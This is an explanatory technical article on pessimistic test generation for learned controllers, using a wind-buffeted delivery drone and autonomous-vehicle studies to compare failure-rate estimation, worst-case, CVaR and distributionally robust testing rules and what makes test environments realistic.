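# Pessimistic test generation: stress-testing learned controllers in realistic but deliberately hard environments

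## Why ordinary testing misses rare failures of learned controllers

In pessimistic test generation, a tester deliberately picks conditions in which an automated controller is likely to fail but which it could really meet in use. Engineers apply the method mainly to learned controllers, which turn observations into actions and get their behaviour from data or trial and error instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. Examples include neural networks that drive cars, land drones or keep simulated robots on their feet. The method belongs to safety validation, the field of checking that systems behave safely where people will use them. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) reviews the field's main algorithms and their uses in cars and aircraft.

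One reason to choose hard conditions on purpose is that random testing can miss rare failures. Good controllers seldom fail, so a tester who draws conditions at random, in their real-life proportions, can run hundreds of thousands of tests and see nothing go wrong, even when the controller has a fault that will eventually destroy something.

### A drone landing in wind

A small delivery drone, for example, has to land on a marked pad. Its controller is a neural network that reads the drone's position, speed and tilt many times a second and sets the speed of the rotors. The environment is everything outside the controller that the tester can set for one landing: the average wind, the strength and timing of gusts, the error in the position sensor, and the weight of the parcel. Together, these settings make up one test case, written x. A run is one complete landing attempt (papers on learned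 controllers often call it an "episode" or "rollout"). Most runs take place in a simulator, a program that uses x and the controller's commands to compute the drone's movement step by step.

The tester also needs a rule, fixed in advance, for deciding whether each run counts as a failure. For the drone, a failure might be touching down outside the pad or faster than two metres per second. Corso and colleagues define a failure as any violation of a stated safety property. One of their examples is that two aircraft must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time.

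Three quantities describe the situation. The nominal distribution p(x) is a model of how often each environment occurs in real use. For the drone, a tester might build it from weather records, so that a light breeze gets a high value and a violent gust in the last metre of descent a low one. The second quantity, f(x), is the chance that the controller fails in environment x. It is a chance because two runs with the same x can end differently: the air may contain turbulence too fine for x to describe, or the controller may make some of its choices at random. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, make this split explicit, and assume that the tester can choose x but can neither see nor set the remaining randomness. Where x fixes everything, f(x) is simply 0 or 1. Finally, the failure rate P is the average of f(x) over the nominal distribution:

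P = ∫ f(x) p(x) dx

As an invented example, suppose that 99% of landings take place in calm air, where the drone crashes once in ten million attempts, and 1% in gusts, where it crashes nine times in ten thousand. The overall crash probability is then P = 0.99 × 0.0000001 + 0.01 × 0.0009, or about 1 in 110,000. Gusty landings account for almost 99% of the crashes, but a tester who samples from p(x) spends 99% of the runs in calm air.

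### What random testing costs

In random testing, also called Monte Carlo testing, the tester repeatedly draws an environment from p(x), runs the controller in it, and records whether the controller fails. If m of n runs end in failure, the estimate of the failure probability P is m/n. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* uses this estimate as the baseline for more efficient methods. The estimate is correct on average and requires no knowledge of how the controller works, but n has to be very large when failures are rare.

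Consider first a tester who only wants to see the controller fail once. A single run passes with probability 1 − P, so n independent runs all pass with probability (1 − P)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of at least one failure, this must be no more than 0.05, which gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − P)

When P is small, ln(1 − P) is about −P, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so the tester needs about 3/P runs. With only 1/P runs, which produce one failure on average, there is still a 37% chance of seeing none, and with 2/P runs the chance is 13.5%.

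Measuring the failure rate P takes far more runs. The number of failures m in n runs has variance nP(1 − P), so the standard error of m/n is √(P(1 − P)/n). Dividing by P gives the relative standard error, which is about 1/√(nP) for small P. Since nP is the expected number of failures, precision depends almost entirely on how many failures the tester sees. A relative standard error of 10% requires 100 expected failures, or about 100/P runs.

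For P = 1/110,000, the two rules give 330,000 runs and 11 million runs. If one simulated landing takes a second, 11 million runs would take 127 days on a single processor. Uesato and colleagues measured this failure rate in a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand in fewer than 300,000 episodes. At that rate, a test of 10,000 runs would show no failure about nine times in ten.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied these calculations to self-driving cars, treating each mile as a run. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a car's rate is no higher, its makers would have to drive it 275 million miles without a death. This follows from the 3/P rule, since n runs without a failure support the claim that P is below about 3/n. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Estimating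 the death rate to within 20% at the same confidence would take them 8.8 billion miles and about 400 years. (That margin corresponds to a relative standard error of roughly 10%, and the paper's formula has a factor of 96 where the rule above has 100.) Injuries and crashes of all kinds are much more common, and Kalra and Paddock found that a few million failure-free miles would be enough for those. Random testing works well for frequent failures, but it takes more runs as the controller improves and failures become rarer.

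Testing the environments systematically is also impractical. Uesato and colleagues described each track in a simulated driving task with twelve numbers. Trying ten values of each in every combination would take a trillion runs, and a real street needs many more than twelve numbers. In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) used the term "curse of rarity" for the problem of finding dangerous events that are rare and lie in a space with many dimensions.

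### Why learning makes the problem worse

Engineers dealt with rare failures long before neural networks, and they did not rely on random tests alone, because they could also read the design. If a hand-written landing program switches modes when the wind passes ten metres per second, a tester can see that threshold in the code and try winds just below and just above it. A learned controller's behaviour is encoded in a large set of numerical weights, so a tester has no such line to read, and nobody has written a specification of what those weights do in a crosswind.

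White-box methods use a system's internals. The strongest of them, formal verification, can prove that no failure exists. Corso and colleagues report that researchers have proved properties of small neural networks by analysing the weights, but that networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large for this. Controllers that large generally need black-box testing, which uses only their inputs and outputs. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) uses black-box testing because it works on systems with neural network components. The same tests also work unchanged when the developers replace the network with a different one. However, a finite number of black-box runs cannot in general prove that no failure exists. More runs only increase confidence, at the slow rate given by the 3/P rule.

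Human intuition about which situations are hard is a poor guide to where a learned controller's faults lie. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, warn that driving systems built on neural networks may fail during routine driving as well as in strange situations. They cite a study in which over 90% of autonomous-vehicle crashes involved no unusual road conditions and no dangerous behaviour beforehand. Most driving takes place in ordinary conditions, so this does not mean an ordinary mile is riskier than a mile in a snowstorm, but a tester who tried only snowstorms would have missed most of those crashes.

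The estimate m/n applies only to the version of the controller that the tester ran, and developers change their controllers often. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) points out that the usual statistical models assume a constant failure probability per mile, and that a software update can break this assumption. More training does not reliably lower the failure rate. When Uesato and colleagues compared fifty versions of their humanoid from successive points in training, some later versions failed more often than earlier ones.

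Waymo's robotaxis passed 100 million miles on public roads in July 2025, according to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), from the American road-safety regulator NHTSA. On 20 August, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. Some cars then began to stop for a school bus and drive on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to an existing feature that keeps the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software wrongly classified the car as blocking the bus. The behaviour appeared only with the August release, so the 100 million earlier miles could not have revealed it.

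Waymo knew of no collisions from the fault and began to roll out a correction on 5 November, eleven weeks after the release. At the two million miles a week that the regulator reported, the whole fleet would have driven about 22 million miles in that time. Kalra and Paddock's calculation calls for 275 million miles, so Waymo replaced the software long before the fleet could have driven enough to test it that way.

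### Four things a tester may want

The two rules for random testing give different answers, one for seeing a failure and the other for measuring how often failures happen. Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks in safety validation, and a fourth has developed alongside them. Each of these four tasks needs its own method.

The most modest aim is to find any failure at all, which is called falsification. It suits developers who are still looking for bugs. A falsification method usually scores each run by how close it came to failing, for instance by the drone's distance from the edge of the pad, and adjusts x to make the score worse. Uesato and colleagues show how narrow this aim is. If the tester knew f(x) exactly, the quickest way to find a failure would be to run the environment where f is highest again and again until the controller failed, which would reveal nothing about any other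 environment.

A search for environments in which a controller fails may find one that hardly ever occurs. For example, developers learn little from a drone crashing in a hurricane. Some testers therefore look for the most likely failure, which is the environment x with the highest probability p(x) among those in which the controller fails. For the drone, this might be a moderate gust just before touchdown. This search needs a model of real conditions as well as a score for danger, and it has to balance the two.

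A controller can fail in several ways, so finding one failure is not enough, even if it is a likely one. The same drone might crash in gusts near the ground, when carrying a heavy parcel, and when its position sensor drifts, and fixing the first problem leaves the other two. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that falsification methods tend to settle on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe, and do not explore the rest. Finding the different kinds of failure is therefore a separate aim, and it requires a method that keeps searching after it finds the first one.

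Whoever approves the drone for use will want the failure rate P, which a raw count of failures the tester went looking for can't provide. If 300 of 1,000 deliberately gusty landings end in a crash, the 30% reflects the tester's choice of wind as much as the drone. Estimating P from it requires correcting for how the tester chose the landings.

Zhao and colleagues add that finding more bugs may not make a system much safer. They cite an old study of large IBM programs in which more than 60% of the faults would each have caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Removing dozens of those faults would barely change P. They also give a simple model for comparing chosen tests with random ones. Suppose one fault causes all failures, at rate q, and developers repair it as soon as a test reveals it. After t random tests, the expected failure rate is q(1 − q)ᵗ. If each chosen test has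 a chance d of revealing the fault, the expected rate is q(1 − d)ᵗ. Chosen tests do better only when d is larger than q, so a tester with mistaken ideas about what is hard can do worse than random testing.

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* argues that fewer methods are needed because estimating the failure rate accomplishes all three tasks that Corso and colleagues list. The estimation also finds failures, and the most likely of them is then easy to pick out. This holds when the estimate succeeds, but a search that stops at the first crash, or at the most likely one, leaves the failure rate P unknown. A developer who only needs one crash to debug has no reason to estimate the rate.

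## What it means for a test to be pessimistic

A test is pessimistic if the tester chose its environment because the controller is likely to do badly there, rather than drawing the environment at random. The test is still pessimistic if the controller does well, for example if a drone lands safely in a violent gust.

Researchers have no single word for this. They use "adversarial tests", "safety-critical scenarios", "stress tests" and "falsification" for overlapping ideas. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, cover safety-critical scenarios and adversarial falsification under one heading. *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (2025), a review of research on self-driving cars, includes adversarial attacks among the ways to stress-test them. Ghosh,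 Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization*, use "falsification", "adversarial" and "pessimistic" in the same paper. Some of the terms are also misleading. "Adversarial" suggests an opponent, even when the difficulty comes from something like wind. "Adaptive stress testing" searches for the most likely failure, which may happen in fairly mild conditions.

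The names for the situations are also unsettled. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) notes that researchers define "critical scenario" in several ways and often treat "corner case" and "edge case" as synonyms. *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), a survey of people who test driving systems, describes corner cases as extreme or rare scenarios in which the system may make a wrong decision. But rarity, described by p(x), is separate from danger, described by f(x). For example, perfectly still air may be rare, but it is easy to land in.

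It is therefore clearer to state the rule by which a tester chose the tests. Five rules are common, and they can give different answers even in a very small example. Suppose that the delivery drone meets four strengths of gust, with these invented numbers:

| Gusts | Frequency p(x) | Chance of failure f(x) | Failures per million landings | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
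| Moderate | 0.09 | 0.001 | 90 | 13% |
| Strong | 0.0099 | 0.05 | 495 | 72% |
| Extreme | 0.0001 | 1 | 100 | 15% |

The failures add up to 685 per million landings, so the failure rate P is 0.000685. Each of the five rules suits a different question about this drone:

| Rule | What the tester wants to know | What the tester does |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | How badly can the controller do in any environment I allow? | Maximise f(x) over an allowed set W |
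| Most likely failure | What is the single most probable way for it to fail? | Maximise p(x) over the environments in which it fails |
| Failure distribution | In what conditions do its failures happen, and in what proportions? | Draw x with probability f(x)p(x)/P |
| Conditional value at risk | How badly does it do, on average, in the worst few per cent of cases? | Average the cost over the worst fraction α |
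| Distributional robustness | How high could the failure rate be if my model of real conditions is wrong? | Maximise the failure rate over a family of nominal distributions |

### The worst case in an allowed set

The tester fixes a set W of allowed environments and looks for the one in which the controller does worst:

x* = argmax f(x), for x in W

For the drone, x* is an extreme gust, because the drone always fails in one. Strong gusts cause about five times as many failures in total because they are more common, but the formula for x* does not include the frequencies p(x).

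If x fully determines the outcome, f(x) is 0 or 1 and all failures tie for worst, so testers replace f with a graded score. Ghosh and colleagues give the example of a quadcopter that must stay below three metres when its battery is under 30%. With battery level b and height h, the score is the larger of b − 0.3 and 3 − h. A score of zero or less is a violation. Lower scores count as more dangerous, so the tester looks for the lowest score in W.

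Which case counts as worst then depends on how the tester built the score. Under this formula, a quadcopter at ten metres with 25% battery scores −0.05, while one at 3.1 metres with an empty battery scores −0.1 and ranks as worse, though most people would want to know about both. *SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem in driving tests, where two scenarios can have the same score but expose different faults. One collision might result from detecting another car too late, and a second from unstable steering. A search that uses only the score may also keep finding the same few kinds of easily produced failure.

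Still, the worst-case rule needs no estimate of p(x), and a controller that cannot fail in the true worst environment cannot fail anywhere else in W. That environment is hard to find, and it may not be the one with the harshest conditions. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, call an autopilot "rational" if passing a hard test implies that it would pass the easier ones. They tested eight openly available autopilots for this property and for a related kind of consistency, and most fell short. A learned drone controller might likewise survive a 15-metre-per-second gust but crash in a 12-metre-per-second one.

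### The most likely failure

Corso and colleagues define the most likely failure as the failing environment with the highest p(x). This assumes that x determines the outcome, which is not true in the gust table, where the drone survives 95% of strong gusts and fails in the rest. The natural extension is to maximise p(x)f(x), the probability that the environment occurs and the controller then fails in it. This selects strong gusts, for which the probability is 0.000495. Choosing the most common gust in which failure is possible would instead select moderate gusts, which cause only 13% of failures.

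The result of this rule depends on how finely the tester describes the environment. Suppose the tester divides strong gusts into ten equally common bands by direction, and the drone fails 5% of the time in each. Then p(x)f(x) for each band is 0.0000495, less than the 0.0001 for extreme gusts, so the most likely failure is now an extreme gust, even though the drone and the weather are the same. With a continuous quantity such as wind speed, a change of units that stretches part of the scale can have the same effect. The most likely failure is a useful example for developers to study, but it may account for only a small share of failures.

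### The failure distribution

Instead of a single environment, the tester can draw many, in the proportions in which they lead to failure:

p(x | failure) = f(x)p(x) / P

*Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023) gives this formula, which follows from Bayes' rule. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) uses the version for a graded score in highway driving, where a run is dangerous if the predicted time to a collision falls below a threshold. For the drone, 1,000 draws would include about 723 strong gusts, 146 extreme ones and 131 moderate ones. Dividing the strong gusts into ten bands does not change their total, because the bands still add up to 723.

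*Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) argues for using this rule instead of searching for a single extreme or likely failure. The formula contains f(x) and P, which the tester does not know. O'Kelly and colleagues therefore call exact sampling impossible in practice and approximate the distribution instead.

The drone might fail in an environment drawn from this distribution, but a crash isn't guaranteed. If the tester flies the drone again in the 1,000 gusts, it will crash in all 146 extreme ones but in only about 36 of the strong ones, for a total of about 182 crashes.

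### The average over the worst few per cent

Conditional value at risk comes from finance, where it measures how much a portfolio might lose in bad times. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, made the case for using it, and measures built from it, in robotics. The tester first gives every outcome a cost Z, which is higher for worse outcomes, and chooses a fraction α, such as 1% or 5%. The value at risk is the lowest cost that Z exceeds with probability no more than α:

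VaR_α(Z) = min { z : Pr(Z > z) ≤ α }

The conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average cost over the worst fraction α:

CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_u(Z) du

Majumdar and Pavone show with a small example why the average is safer to use than the threshold. One controller has a cost of 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. A second has a cost of 1, 1.99 or ten billion, with the same probabilities. At α = 0.3, the value at risk is 2 for the first controller and 1.99 for the second, so a tester who compared them by value at risk would choose the second. The conditional value at risk is 2.67 for the first and 6.7 billion for the second. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) explains that value at risk limits how often failures happen but gives no information about how severe they are.

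For the gusts, the tester can use the chance of failure f(x) as the cost. The worst 1% of landings consists of all the extreme gusts (0.0001) and all the strong ones (0.0099), so

CVaR₁% = (0.0001 × 1 + 0.0099 × 0.05) / 0.01 = 0.0595

In the worst 1% of conditions, the drone fails about 6% of the time. α controls how pessimistic the measure is. When α is 100%, the result is the ordinary failure rate, 0.000685. When α is 0.01%, only extreme gusts remain and the result is 1, as in the worst-case rule. If the cost records only whether each landing failed, CVaR adds little, because it equals P/α for any α above P. It is more useful for costs that vary, such as the speed of an impact or the price of repairs.

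To estimate CVaR from M runs, a tester sorts them by cost and averages the worst αM, with αM rounded up to a whole number. *RiSE-Drive* (2026) uses this calculation in a driving system to compare possible paths, because a ranking by average score alone would be insensitive to rare bad outcomes. However, the estimate uses very few runs, only ten for 1,000 random landings at α = 1%. Nine times in ten, none of those landings includes an extreme gust, and even a tester who knew f(x) exactly would then get 0.05 or less instead of 0.0595.

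### The worst case over plausible distributions

Errors in p(x) affect the most likely failure, the failure distribution and CVaR, and the tester had to estimate p(x) from limited data. Distributional robustness makes an allowance for those errors. The tester specifies a family 𝒫 of nominal distributions that might be correct, and finds the highest failure rate among them:

P_robust = max ∫ f(x) p′(x) dx, for p′ in 𝒫

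Suppose the weather records are too short to establish how often extreme gusts occur, and the true frequency could be up to ten times the estimate. If the extra gusts replace calm weather, the failure rate could be as high as 0.001585, more than double the original rate.

The family can be defined in several ways. Majumdar and Pavone mention fixing known properties, such as the average, and allowing every distribution that has them. *PAC-Bayes Control* (2018) allows every distribution within a set divergence of the original. A divergence measures how much two distributions differ. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, for example, compares the probabilities they assign to the same events. Cherenson, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties*, use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one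 distribution into another. They compare the share of failures in sampled runs with a threshold that accounts for this distance, and apply the method to controllers for a racing car and a fighter jet.

The choice matters most for conditions missing from the data. If p gives extreme gusts zero probability, so does every distribution within a finite Kullback–Leibler divergence of p. A Wasserstein family can include extreme gusts because it allows some probability to move from strong gusts to extreme ones.

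The other rules that give a worst or average figure are special cases of this one. A family that contains only p gives the ordinary failure rate. A family whose distributions each put all their weight on a single environment gives the worst case. *Make Sure You're Unsure* (2021) treats the standard worst-case test of an image classifier this way. CVaR is equivalent to a family in which no environment is more than 1/α times as common as in p. With α = 1%, extreme gusts can be 100 times as common, which makes them 1% of landings, and strong gusts can make up the other 99%. The failure rate is then 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0595, the same figure as before. A tester who uses CVaR to allow for bad luck therefore also allows for certain errors in the weather model.

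### Where the rules go wrong

The main weakness of the worst-case rule is that it can select an extremely improbable catastrophe. Suppose one landing in a trillion meets a tornado, which always destroys the drone. If the allowed set includes tornadoes, the worst case may well be a tornado, and the tester would then learn nothing about strong gusts. Majumdar and Pavone remark that a car whose goal was never to crash would never leave the garage. Under the failure distribution, by contrast, a tornado would come up about once in 685 million draws, and tornadoes have almost no effect on CVaR at 1%.

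That is reasonable if the tornado destroys one drone, like any other crash. It would have to be 685 million times as bad as an ordinary crash to add as much to the average harm. Some catastrophes could be that bad, and a pass-or-fail score would hide them. In *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, Paté-Cornell (2025) defines risk by the probabilities of failures together with their consequences, and says that even the average harm is not a sufficient summary. She recommends giving the probability that losses exceed each of several levels.

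Mild but common failures cause the opposite problem. Suppose the drone lands a few centimetres outside the pad in one of every hundred calm landings. This does no damage, but the tester's rule counts it as a failure. The failure rate P rises from 0.000685 to 0.009685, and calm air now accounts for 93% of failures. A tester who samples from the failure distribution will mostly see harmless landings, and the most likely failure is one of them. The worst case is still an extreme gust, and CVaR at 1% is still 0.0595 because calm air is not in the worst 1% of conditions, so neither of those rules would ever reveal the new fault. A tester can see the fault in proportion by giving each outcome a severity score. If a crash scores 1,000 times as high as a landing just off the pad, the harmless landings make up 93% of failures but only about 1% of the average score.

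The allowed set can cause errors in both directions. If it is too wide, the worst case may be a hurricane that no drone could survive, so good and bad controllers get the same result. Li and colleagues call this false rejection. They criticise driving tests in which other cars cut in suddenly or break traffic rules aggressively, and the tester never checks whether the car under test could have braked hard enough. Part of what makes a test realistic is that a competent controller could have avoided the failure. A family of distributions can also be too wide. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) examined how simulator errors affect guarantees for Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot. When the starting state varied less than it did in the simulator, the theoretical allowance for error was too pessimistic, because the change had made the guarantee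 more reliable.

If the set is too narrow, the test misses failures. A tester whose weather records contain no extreme gusts would calculate a failure rate of 0.000585, about 15% too low, and a worst-case chance of failure of 5% instead of 100%. Sampling from the failure distribution can't correct this, because it never produces an environment that has zero probability under p(x). O'Kelly and colleagues accept that their accident probabilities are meaningful only to the extent that testers can estimate normal traffic. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends that testers who try only some of the relevant conditions say which ones and limit their claims to those.

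Tests inside the allowed set can also be too easy. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a car approaches a green light at a speed that lets it through without slowing down. A reckless driver would also pass this test.

### Why a count of failures is not a failure rate

The number of failures depends heavily on the rule used to select environments. In 1,000 landings in the worst-case environment, the same drone crashes 1,000 times, compared with about 182 times in 1,000 environments from the failure distribution and about 60 times in 1,000 from the worst 1% of conditions. In 1,000 ordinary landings, the expected number of crashes is 0.7, and only this figure estimates how often the drone would fail in use. Rahmani and colleagues say that connecting such counts to real-world risk requires statistical methods that account for how often each scenario occurs. A tester who knows the probability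 of choosing each test can do this by weighting the results.

Uncorrected counts are also unreliable for comparing two versions of a controller. Suppose the developers completely fix the drone's behaviour in strong gusts and change nothing else. The failure rate falls by 72%, from 0.000685 to 0.00019. In the worst-case test, the new version still crashes 1,000 times out of 1,000. On the 1,000 gusts drawn from the old version's failure distribution, crashes fall by only 20%, from about 182 to 146, because most of those crashes happened in extreme gusts. In the tests from the worst 1% of conditions, crashes fall by 83%, from about 60 to 10, which overstates the improvement.

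## What it means for a test environment to be realistic

The word "realistic" covers four requirements, and a test can meet one while failing another. The environment should be physically possible. It should be probable enough in real use to matter. It should look right to the controller's sensors. Any failure in it should also be avoidable, which means that a competent controller could have prevented it in the same environment. Four tests of the landing drone show the differences:

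| Test | Requirement it meets | Requirement it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A downdraught stronger than the rotors' full thrust hits the drone half a metre above the pad | Physically possible | Avoidable |
| A moderate gust arrives just before touchdown, in a simulator whose position sensor never makes an error | Probable enough | Looks right to the sensors |
| The sensors make their usual small errors, but a 15-metre-per-second wind reverses direction in a thousandth of a second | Looks right to the sensors | Physically possible |
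| Twenty moderate gusts hit from alternate sides, exactly one second apart, and a good controller could correct for each | Avoidable | Probable enough |

These shortcomings affect the result in different ways. A crash in impossible wind is weak evidence about real landings. A crash in improbable wind may expose a real fault, but one that adds almost nothing to the failure rate P. A safe landing with an error-free sensor is unreliable evidence, because ordinary sensor errors might have caused a crash. A tester estimating P has to count unavoidable crashes because they still destroy drones, but a tester looking for faults to fix can discard them because they reveal no fault in the controller.

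### Building a nominal distribution from driving records

To judge whether an environment is probable enough, a tester needs the nominal distribution p(x). One way to get it is to count what happens on real roads. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, by a University of Michigan team led by Shuo Feng, does this with records from two projects. In one, 2,842 equipped vehicles, including 98 cars with a full recording system, covered 34.9 million miles in Ann Arbor. In the other, 108 drivers used sixteen Honda Accords for more than 40 days. Ten times a second, the equipment logged the positions, speeds and accelerations of the vehicles it detected.

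From these records, the team kept only highway driving at 20 to 40 metres per second (45 to 90 miles per hour), on dry roads and in daylight. That left more than 186 million data points, with about 14,000 lane changes. The team sorted the data into six situations: driving freely, following another car, cutting in, and changing lanes with no, one or two adjacent vehicles. It then reduced what a driver can do in the next second to 33 manoeuvres. Two are lane changes, left and right, and the other 31 are levels of acceleration from −4 to 2 m/s², in steps of 0.2.

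The probability of manoeuvre u in state s, where the state consists of the relevant gaps and speeds, is its share of the matching records:

P(u | s) = (records of u in state s) / (all records in state s)

As an invented example, suppose the data contain 10,000 moments in which a driver is 30 metres behind another car and both are travelling at 30 m/s. If the driver brakes at 2 m/s² in 30 of them, that manoeuvre has a probability of 0.003 in that situation.

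To simulate traffic, a program draws starting positions and speeds from the recorded distributions, and then draws one manoeuvre per vehicle per second. Given the current state, the vehicles choose independently, so the probability of a whole environment is a product:

p(x) = P(s(0)) × ∏ₖ ∏ᵢ P(uᵢ(k) | s(k))

Here s(0) is the starting state and uᵢ(k) is the manoeuvre of vehicle i in second k. A tester can use this formula to calculate the probability of any particular sequence of traffic. The team needed this calculation because they later made some of the vehicles adversarial at selected moments.

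To check the model, the Michigan team simulated about 20,000 kilometres of driving and found speeds and gaps very similar to the recorded ones. Two standard traffic models, with settings from Virginia and Shanghai, produced unnatural distributions, but the team could not measure the mismatch because it lacked the data behind those settings. Matching ordinary speeds and gaps is weak evidence that the model reproduces dangerous moments. American drivers average 479,000 miles between highway accidents, about 40 times the distance simulated. A stricter check would compare the model with crash statistics.

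The model's simplifications also matter most in dangerous moments. A manoeuvre that nobody performed in a given state gets a probability of zero, so the simulated traffic never performs it there. The hardest braking in the model is 4 m/s², about half of what tyres allow on a dry road, so simulated cars cannot make a full emergency stop. The 14,000 lane changes are spread across four of the six situations and many combinations of gaps and speeds within each, so some probabilities must rest on very few examples. Every simulated lane change takes one second at constant speed, though real ones usually take several seconds.

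A model that treats drivers as independent makes some coincidences too rare. If two drivers in neighbouring lanes each brake hard in one second out of a thousand, the model has them brake hard together in only one second out of a million. On a real road, debris across both lanes, which the model leaves out, could make them brake at the same moment.

The model is restricted to dry highways in daylight, so a failure rate calculated from it may be far too low for rain or darkness. The team treats the appearance of the environment as a separate problem. It used CARLA, an open driving simulator, to produce images for the car's sensors, and it lists the lack of perception tests, such as tests in different weather, as a limitation.

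### Using a requirement as an upper limit

Sensor errors are harder to count than lane changes, because their distributions are complex, expensive to measure and different for each piece of hardware. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial self-driving truck in simulations where another vehicle cuts in front of it. Here x is the sequence of errors in the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. They based p(x) on a requirement for how accurate the sensors must be, rather than on measured errors, and treated it as an upper limit.

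The errors follow a normal distribution with an average of zero. The standard deviation grows with the distance to the other vehicle, both ahead and to the side:

σ_ahead = 0.02 × (distance ahead) + 1

σ_side = 0.00625 × (distance to the side) + 0.2

In metres, a vehicle 50 ahead and 4 to the side gives standard deviations of 2 and 0.225.

This approach avoids the need for measurements, and the results do not depend on one particular sensor. Any sensor that meets the requirement should make errors no larger than the simulated ones, so Warner and colleagues expect the truck to be at least as safe with it as in the simulation. The truck's maker could then change sensor suppliers without building a new error model.

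The drawback is that p(x) no longer describes how often anything happens, so a failure rate calculated from it is at best an upper limit. The most likely failure under p(x) may be one that the installed sensor hardly ever causes, and engineers may spend weeks fixing it.

Even the upper limit is uncertain, because it applies to each reading separately. Suppose the installed sensor's errors have a standard deviation of 1 metre at 50 metres, half the permitted value, but each error persists for thirty readings. The average error over those readings is then a metre or more about 32% of the time. In the simulation, thirty independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 metres largely cancel out, and their average reaches a metre only about 0.6% of the time. If the truck's software smooths its readings, the installed sensor's persistent errors could be more dangerous than the simulated ones,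 even though they are typically smaller. To set a true upper limit, a tester would have to include in the requirement how long an error may last.

### Staying within physical limits

Physical possibility is easier to enforce than probability, because engineers already have equations for how most machines move. *Feasible and Stressful Trajectory Generation for Mobile Robots* (Hildebrandt, Elbaum and colleagues, 2020) uses such equations to generate difficult routes for drones. Each test gives the drone a sequence of points to visit inside a 30-metre cube. With 250 points to choose from, there are more than 15 million three-point routes, many of which require turns or accelerations that the drone cannot produce.

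The program rejects impossible routes while it builds them. It starts from the drone's current position, speed and tilt, and tries different combinations of rotor speeds. Five settings for each of four rotors, for example, make 5⁴ = 625 combinations. For each combination, the program uses the equations of motion to calculate the drone's next position. The smallest convex shape around all these positions is the reachable set, and the program extends the route only to points inside it. Hildebrandt and colleagues describe this as an approximation. The shape can include places the drone could not actually reach, and the program assumes that the drone arrives at each point level and without rotating.

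Hildebrandt and colleagues compared this method, which uses the full equations, with two that need less computation, and gave each two hours. One of the two ignored physics, and the other assumed the drone could reach any point within range at top speed, whatever direction it was already moving in. These two methods produced more valid routes when the routes were very short, but they produced none of eight points. The full equations produced 85 valid routes of eight points, but only one of fifty.

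A scoring rule picked the valid routes most likely to throw the drone off course. Across four simulated flight controllers, the best hand-written rules increased the largest deviation by an average of 55.9% over random valid routes. The increase was only 10% for a controller that always flew at a slow two metres per second. For a commercial drone, a rule learned from simulated flights increased deviations by 26% in simulation and by a similar amount outdoors, where the drone strayed up to six metres. These valid routes may still be improbable, since a delivery drone may never have to make several sharp turns at full speed.

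For these routes, being possible is almost the same as failure being avoidable, because a drone that can reach every point can also stay on course. In traffic, a scenario can be possible even when failure is unavoidable. A car may cut in and brake well within its own physical limits and still leave the car behind it unable to avoid a crash.

### Checking that the failure was avoidable

After each run, Warner and colleagues checked whether any collision had been avoidable. One of their search methods produced nine collisions in 300 runs. In four of them, the truck would have had to brake harder than 7 m/s², which it could not do, so they classed these as unavoidable and the other five as failures of the planning software. This check is weak because the required braking passed the limit only 0.23 seconds before impact, on average, and the truck might have been able to stop if it had braked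 earlier.

A stronger check specifies the moment from which the controller could have reacted. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, used signal temporal logic for this, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. One of their statements requires the car ahead to brake harder than 3.5 m/s² for a full second, so that the car under test would hit it by carrying on as before. A program starts with an ordinary traffic scene and changes the other car's motion as little as it can to make the statement true.

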